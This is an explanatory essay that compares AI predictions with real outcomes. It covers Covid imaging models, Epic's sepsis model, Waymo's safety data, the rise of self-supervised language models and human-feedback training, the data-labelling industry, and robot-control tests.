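In 2020 hundreds of research groups trained programs to recognise Covid-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 looked relevant, and examined the 61 that were documented well enough to assess. Many of these reported accuracies above 90%, but the reviewers judged none of the programs fit for clinical use.

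One common mistake shows how distribution shift works. Sixteen of the 61 studies took their pictures of ordinary pneumonia from a public collection in which all the patients were children aged one to five, while the Covid patients were adults. Suppose a group trains a program on 1,000 adults with Covid and 1,000 small children with pneumonia. A program that has learned only to tell adults from children will classify every picture correctly, including the held-out ones, because those come from the same two collections. If a hospital then uses it on 1,000 adults with a cough, 100 of whom have Covid, it will diagnose Covid in all of them and be wrong about 900.

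The program is the same, but its rule stopped working because it relied on a connection between age and diagnosis that held in the training data and not in the hospital. Less obvious connections can mislead a program in the same way. Radiographers often X-ray patients who are too sick to stand from the front, so a program may learn to recognise the camera position instead of the disease.

Other researchers tested for such shortcuts by removing the lungs from the pictures. They measured the result by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Without the lungs, a program could still identify which collection a picture came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1. It could even "diagnose" Covid with an AUC of 0.68.

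The usual safeguard is to test a program on data from another source. Only 13 of the 61 groups had tried this, and one of them had accidentally tested its program on its own training data. That mistake was easy to make because public data collections often included copies of one another under new names.

The review is strong evidence about a hurried field of research. But it covers published studies, most of which never led to a product, so it doesn't measure how often medical AI fails in regular use. The review found the evidence for these programs inadequate, but a few of them might still have worked. That question is much less urgent now, since swab tests were the standard method of diagnosis in 2020 and remained so.

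### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every fifteen minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. In all but 183 of those 843 stays, doctors had already given antibiotics in time, so the model caught one patient who had not been treated promptly for every 38 stays with an alert.

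Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but objected to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for "predicting" something the doctor knew.

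Distribution shift probably accounts for some of the rest. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes results for nine hospitals in one network. At the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. It was 0.72 at two hospitals where the share was between 4% and 5%. A likely reason is that very sick patients often have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests from other causes, which makes it harder to pick out those with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all outside tests of the model.

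In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

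| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases too early to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

The revised model beat the old one at all four, so the outsiders' criticism of 2021 was a poor guide to the model Epic would sell a few years later. Still, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count. At Michigan nearly a third of the sepsis patients had no reliable score for this reason (last column), and the AUC excludes them. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, though nobody has yet shown that it reduces deaths. More than a hundred health organisations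 still used the original.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, sometimes waiting ten weeks for a result. Google's deep-learning system identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

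For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics and watched them use the system, which checks eye photographs for disease. To protect its accuracy, the system rejected blurred or dark photographs. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, because nurses often worked in poor light with dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one clinic screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

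The main trouble with Google's eye-screening system was that many patients got no answer, whereas Watson and the Covid programs had given doubtful ones. Its accuracy held up well in a larger trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients in the Thai national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Specialists checked every picture as a precaution, so the trial does not show how patients would fare without that check. In 2024 Google licensed the system to partners in Thailand and India, with a target of six million screenings over ten years.

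### Trials in which medical AI helped

A system's accuracy is rarely enough to show whether it helps patients. A better test is to randomly assign some patients to care with the system and the rest to ordinary care.

The largest such trial so far is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program first rated each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only those rated highest. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and doctors found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group. Finding more cancers is not always better, since some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore counted cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI group had 1.55 per thousand women and the ordinary group had 1.76. The difference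 could be chance, but the trial gives good evidence that reducing the number of readings did not make screening worse.

Even the original Epic model did some good when a hospital planned carefully how to use it. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues sent its alerts to emergency doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Inaccurate warnings can be useful if they take little effort to check and someone is assigned to check them.

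The programs in both trials were narrow, but broader systems also perform differently in practice than in the laboratory. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. But volunteers who used the same kind of chatbot did worse than people who used an ordinary web search, largely because of how the volunteers phrased their questions.

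### Driverless cars

Carmakers and technology companies gave unusually clear dates for self-driving cars, which makes their forecasts easy to check.

| Company and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Still testing driverless cars in 2026 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
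| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Postponed the launch in 2019 and gave up robotaxis in 2024 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | Opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, far below this size |

All four were wrong about the date or the scale. Part of the reason is that a car can learn most ordinary driving fairly quickly, because it is repetitive, but there are many rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and no collection of past drives covers them all. Proving safety also takes a long time. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A company can therefore film a faultless drive of a thousand miles and still know almost nothing about how its cars compare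 with human drivers.

Sceptics were right that the industry had oversold driverless cars. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* cited Gary Marcus for that criticism at the end of 2020. Some sceptics also made forecasts. A 2019 article on the website of UNU-MERIT, a research institute in the Netherlands, said that driverless cars were absent from the roads and that technical limits would keep them away "for a long time". The cars were almost absent in 2019, but the forecast, though it gave no date, has not held up well.

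Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By September 2026 it was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, relayed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 of them in San Francisco. In California alone Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides that September, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the nationwide total is around four million a month, the figure in Herger's headline, Waymo gives about 130,000 rides a day, roughly an eighth of the million daily trips it had talked about in 2018.

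Waymo's cars still need human help. Between July and September 2026, its remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles. The cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Earlier in the year, Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries (about three instead of 58). Waymo chose the comparison, and one of its choices raises the human figure: it assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large.

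An independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer per mile for Waymo than for people. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, based on nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

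Both comparisons have limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the institute's study, and that an empty car has no occupants to injure. The lack of occupants weakens the injury figures more than the count of all crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The American rate is roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

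The evidence therefore supports only the claim that these cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where Waymo runs them. They are a good example of narrow AI, since they can only drive, and only in some places. Their narrowness did not stop them from working, but it meant that Waymo had to prepare each new area separately, which helps explain why the service grew so much later than its promoters expected.

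### How many firms used AI

In 2017, only about 2.8% of US firms were using or testing machine learning, according to the US Census Bureau's 2018 business survey. Predictions of rapid change implied faster adoption. According to the UNU-MERIT article, adoption was slow because of a lack of data and of people to analyse it.

However, the share of firms is a misleading measure because most firms are tiny. According to an analysis of the same survey, fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, but those firms employed about 18% of workers. Many owners also use machine learning without thinking of it as such. A hairdresser who advertises on Google and finds new customers through its maps depends on several machine-learning systems, but might sincerely tell the Census Bureau that the salon uses none.

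In September 2023 the bureau began asking firms every two weeks whether they used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 3.7% to 9.7% by August 2025. Late that year the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share rose to about 18%. Some of that last increase comes from the new wording. The earlier growth, measured with the original question, followed the arrival of chatbots that need neither a firm's own data nor its own engineers, the two obstacles the sceptics had named. The surveys give little information about how much work AI does in these firms, since a company that tries a chatbot once a week can count the same as one that uses it for all its customer service.

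### AI start-ups without AI

In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that others classed as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI played a material part in the product. Outside websites had often applied the label, and MMC did not show that the founders had lied, although newspapers reported the finding as a scandal about fake AI. But the founders had little reason to correct the mistake, because start-ups with an AI label raised between 15% and 50% more money.

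MMC invested in AI companies, so it had an interest in telling genuine AI companies from the rest. Its finding also means that about 60% of the start-ups did use AI, though that doesn't guarantee they were useful. According to Scientific American, the technology analyst Jeffrey Funk looked at 40 AI start-ups in health care, finance, transport and other industries and concluded that many were much less valuable to society than the hype suggested.

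The same study would be less informative in 2026, because any start-up can now connect its product to a language model in an afternoon and truthfully say that it uses AI. An investor therefore has to ask what the product adds to the model.

### People behind the machine

Some firms sold human work as the work of a machine. A UNU-MERIT article calls this "pseudo-AI" and describes online assistants that were really people typing. The article gives no figures, and nobody has a reliable count. How much of the work people did varied a good deal among the known cases.

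- Expensify, which processes business expenses, advertised software that read receipts automatically. In 2017 it emerged that the company had posted some of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk for people to type in.
- Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops let customers leave without passing a till, while cameras and software worked out the bill. The Information reported in 2024 that staff, many of them in India, had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said that they mostly labelled data to improve the system.
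- Nate, a shopping app, raised more than $40 million by promising that AI would complete purchases on any website. In 2025 American prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, alleging that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders.

A firm may sensibly have staff handle the cases that its software cannot, so human help is not deceptive in itself. Waymo does this too, and the California regulator publishes how often. The useful figure is the share of cases that people handle, and whether it falls over time. If 700 of every 1,000 sales need a person, the firm has paid for cameras and software and kept most of the labour. If only 40 do, one worker can support many machines. Customers and investors usually cannot see this number, so a polished demonstration is poor evidence of what a system can do alone.

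### Well-known failures and ordinary successes

Watson, the first sepsis model and the self-driving car projects that missed their dates are famous because they went wrong. They also involved unusually hard and dangerous jobs. A list of such cases can show that a type of failure occurs, but not how common it is among deployed systems.

Patel and colleagues come closer to a fair sample for one company. They collected 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. These are the AUC figures:

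| What the tool predicts | Epic's own figure | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Sepsis, original model | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Three of the tools did about as well as Epic had reported or only slightly worse, and the other three did much worse. Some of the outside studies were harder tests than Epic's because they covered only particular groups. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 among 215,731 older adults but 0.73 among patients whose cancer had spread. As a group, the tools performed better than the sepsis model alone but worse than Epic had reported.

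Outside hospitals, the most successful narrow systems attracted little attention because they worked. Google Translate was already handling more than 100 billion words a day in 2016, when Google replaced its translation method with a neural network. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in a sample of fairly simple sentences. Web search, speech recognition and ad selection also depended on machine learning, and advertising brought Google about $135 billion in 2019. Even in the sceptical Scientific American article, the writer mentions using such programs to pick a present, find a building in Brooklyn and gather information for the column.

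These systems worked under easier conditions than Watson or a driverless car. A bad search result wastes a few seconds, and the user notices and tries again. The companies also collected billions of new examples from the people they served, so they could retrain the systems as the data changed. A hospital that buys a sepsis model gets far fewer cases, learns the right answer late or never, and may harm a patient when the model is wrong. The harm an error does and the supply of new data explain the difference in results better than narrowness does, since the systems that failed were as narrow as those that succeeded.

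## How training without labels widened what one model can do

A sepsis model can't read a mammogram, and a driverless taxi can't sort post. Each needed its own data and training. From 2020, language models showed that a great many tasks don't need separate data and training, because most of a language model's training uses no labels and isn't aimed at any one task.

### Predicting the next word

Researchers call this kind of training self-supervised pretraining. Stanford's lecture slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* describe removing a word from a text, having the network guess it, and adjusting the network if the guess is wrong. In the models behind chatbots, the hidden word is normally the next one. The network uses the text so far to give every word in its vocabulary a probability. In an example from Waterloo NLP's lecture slides, the text is "The cat sat on the", and the network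 gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01.

The loss for one guess depends only on the word that really came next:

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to that word)

A network that was certain of the right word has a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Over a text of n words, training tries to reduce the average:

average loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

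where p₁ is the probability given to the first word, p₂ the probability given to the second after reading the first, and so on.

If the original sentence ended in "bench", training raises the score for "bench" and lowers the scores for all other words. Each score changes in proportion to the gap between the word's probability and its correct value, which is 1 for "bench" and 0 for every other word. The last column shows one deliberately large adjustment, treating all the remaining words as a single word.

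| Next word | Probability before | Loss if this word is correct | Probability after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| bench | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| dog | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| all others | 0.19 | | 0.15 |

The loss on this sentence falls from 1.20 to 0.58. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores, and it makes far smaller changes because other texts will continue with "mat".

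This is the same procedure that trained the spam filter, but with a different loss and the next word as the label. Nobody has to add that label, because it is already in the text. A page of 500 words provides about 500 training examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion words and pieces of words. Labeling them by hand, at two seconds each, would have taken about 167 million hours, or a year of work for 83,000 people.

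The exercises also vary widely. A network needs a fact to continue "The capital of Kenya is", arithmetic to continue "38 + 45 =", and translation to continue an English sentence followed by "In French:". Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, therefore describes next-word prediction on a large body of text as learning a huge number of tasks at once. Nobody chooses these tasks, and a model practises each one about as often as it appears in the text.

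Wei adds in a lecture that the skills improve at different rates. If sums make up 0.2% of a text, a model that goes from solving none of them to solving 90% improves its overall accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Overall accuracy can therefore rise smoothly while a new ability appears almost unnoticed. This is one reason people who knew the systems of 2018 well could be surprised by those of 2020.

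### The GPT-3 experiment

Language models trained in this way existed before GPT-3, but engineers still had to retrain them for each use. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this retraining took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. To test whether a large enough model could do without those examples, they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered collection of web pages, 22% from pages that people had linked to, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia.

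They then gave GPT-3 tasks purely as text. The prompt contained an instruction, a worked example or as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100, followed by a new case to complete. The weights stayed the same throughout, so the model had only the prompt to tell it what the task was. These are some of the scores, mostly percentages of correct answers:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best earlier system |
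|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Ending of a short story | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| What happens next in a description | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Questions from the WebQuestions test | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Questions from the Natural Questions test | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 beat the best earlier system on two of these six tasks and lost on the other four, so in 2020 a broader model was still less skilled at some tasks. It also struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a single network had produced all of these scores, and nobody had trained it for any of the tasks.

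GPT-3 could also use a made-up word sensibly in a sentence after reading its definition once. This is close to what Gary Marcus had asked for with his "schmister" example, although using a word in a sentence is easier than working out who counts as a schmister.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a programming error left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They estimated that the effect was small on most tests and marked those where it might not be. They also left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from its training.

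The experiment showed that a new task does not always need its own labelled data and its own training, as the argument from narrowness had assumed. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the change as a move from networks that were each trained on labelled data for one task to models that people can prompt to do arbitrary tasks. The experiment did not answer Marcus's other main objection, that networks fail on cases unlike their training data.

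*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a sceptical column by a historian in Communications of the ACM, describes a test of ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning a car from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this perfectly. The historian then wrote six versions, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, even when the host had just revealed the car, evidently because it relied on the familiar form of the puzzle.

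The test shows how that version of ChatGPT failed, but it used only six variants of one famous puzzle, and later models may well solve them. The column also suggested that building text one word at a time hinders new ideas. That now looks wrong, since language models have proved new theorems.

### Where human judgement came back

A pretrained model continues text, even when that doesn't help the user. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to many of roughly 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's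 own answers, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare per prompt.

A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r of the preferred answer − r of the other))))

If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss 1.31. OpenAI then trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model to score its answers so that people did not have to rate every one. The training penalised the model for drifting too far from the version that imitated human answers, as Facebook's negotiating programs had drifted from English.

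Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. On tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The kind of label mattered more than the number of labels. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of labelled tasks, using about a million examples from each, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times in five. The collections contained mostly tasks with easily checked answers, such as sorting texts into categories. Sorting and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while well over half were for open-ended writing or ideas. InstructGPT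 had some advantage because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts.

InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its human examples were over 96% English and contained little code. The contractors had taught it something fairly general about following instructions, along with their own preferences, and any two of them agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

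Developers soon used AI for part of the judging. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model compares two answers against a list of written principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but the people who write the principles still decide what counts as better, and the judging model's mistakes can carry over into the model being trained.

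For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It can run code to test whether it works, or compare the answer to a sum with the correct one. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a programming problem and four pass the tests. Training makes the steps in those four more likely and the steps in the others less likely, then moves on to another problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

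Code and mathematics share some of the advantages that Go had offered AlphaGo, but the checker has to be right. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, reports that 59.4% of 138 problems examined in one well-known programming test had serious faults. Training that uses such tests can reward bad answers and punish good ones.

Most professional work can't be checked automatically. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) explains that nobody can test an advertisement or a financial analysis by running it, as one can with a program. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good answer must contain. The feature follows a writer, identified as Katya, who lost content-marketing work to AI and then found work training it. On one project, she joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each,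 and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. A single task took hours, and the project stopped without warning two days after Katya started.

### What the labelling industry sells

The best-known supplier of this work is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 to match software engineers with employers. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) describes its main products as tasks and scoring criteria written by experts. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of office software such as Excel and Slack where AI agents can practise without damaging real files. 硅星人Pro reports a similar shift in China, from labels to tasks, practice environments and automatic checkers. A record of someone completing a whole piece of work can sell there for around 10,000 yuan.

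Pay at the top is far above the $2 an hour that the typical Mechanical Turk worker earned. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers. But The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, so many of them must work short hours or earn much less than the lawyers. Foody's company statement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, so fewer than one in a hundred would be getting paid on a given day.

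The buyers are mainly the companies that make the leading models. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a financial document cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The more widely quoted figure of $2 billion a year is June's revenue multiplied by twelve. Foody says makers of open models and large companies outside the AI industry are now buying too, and announced in November 2026 that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier.

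American firms also sell to Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these firms. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027.

The sceptics of the 2010s were right that machine learning depended on human work, and it still does. But that dependence no longer implies that a system is narrow. A hundred thousand labelled scratches on phone screens produced a system that could only find such scratches, whereas a lawyer's grading criteria now improve one part of a model that can already do thousands of other things.

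### Whether supervised systems still earn more

Single-task systems trained on labelled data are also still in use. In a 2023 interview with VentureBeat, Andrew Ng predicted that supervised learning would create more value than generative AI "in the next couple of years". Ng had a financial interest in supervised learning, since his company Landing AI sold tools for building such systems from labelled pictures.

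The prediction was probably right for the period it covered. In 2024 Google and Meta together earned over $400 billion from advertising, which supervised systems help to place, while OpenAI took in about $4 billion. Only part of the advertising revenue is due to machine learning, since companies sold advertising long before it existed. But if better targeting accounted for a tenth of that revenue, it would be about ten times what OpenAI took in.

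It is much harder to judge whether this holds in 2026, because firms report their earnings by product, not by training method, and many products now combine both kinds of system. Revenue also leaves out the value people get from chatbots they don't pay for. Very general models could exist even if advertising systems earn the most.

### How general the models of 2026 are

Writing software and proving theorems both involve producing text that a computer can check, so success at both is only moderate evidence of breadth. Controlling a body is further from what language models first learned to do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a general-purpose model in September 2026. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version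 was very good.

The painting was a single demonstration, chosen by the company's own employee. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a proper test. The firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with changes to the room, lighting, layout and task details.

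GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra made no mistakes in playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

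Results on real robots are similarly mixed. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot tried sixteen tasks thirty times each. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, though a person who failed this often would still seem very clumsy. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

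According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models now hold the top two places in its ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robots. If engineers always face trade-offs, as Kevin Kelly argues, one would expect the specialised systems to win. GPT-3 lost to specialised systems on most of the tasks in the table, so the balance has changed since 2020, at least in robotics. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that the cleverest systems cost the most. On the five tests Playground has followed longest, the best controller reliably completes 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

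Even recent statements about what these models can't do may be out of date. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that the leading models could not control humanoid robots without a separately trained controller, and mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. The two tests used different setups, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

The humanoid test is also relevant to Marcus's surviving objection. GPT-6.2 Astra was much more robust than A3C, the game-playing program, which failed at *Breakout* when the paddle sat a few pixels higher. Astra coped with new rooms and layouts after five rounds of practice, with no change to its weights. But without a full account of what Astra was trained on, outsiders can't tell whether it applied its general skills to an unfamiliar body or had already trained on many simulated robots.

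## How capability forecasts compare with test results and with real work

One model can now write software, prove theorems and control a simulated robot. Enthusiasts and sceptics both made predictions about such abilities, and enough of those predictions included dates that we can check them. Company heads mostly predicted dates that were too early for their broadest claims, while researchers and professional forecasters often predicted dates that were too late, especially in mathematics. But most of these forecasts concern tests, and models that do very well on tests have done less well on the work people give them.

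### Company heads and sceptics

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any single person, probably by the end of 2025 | Nobody had built such a system |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | Programmers took up coding agents, but agents for other office work found few users |
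| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | By his account, true that autumn of many teams at Anthropic, but not of the industry |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Popular press reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning is over | Some critical articles, then GPT-3 and its successors |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | GPT-4 a year later, and steady progress since |
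| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Correct by most definitions |

As a rule of thumb, Todd (2026) suggests in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that what company heads promise in six months takes between six and 18 months. The rule fits Amodei's forecast fairly well. If the same proportion applied to Musk's forecast, which looked 20 months ahead, he would have until April 2029, so the rule allows almost any delay in longer forecasts.

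OpenAI did better with a narrower goal. In autumn 2025 it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it declared that it had met the goal on time. However, this was the company's own assessment, and it also reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

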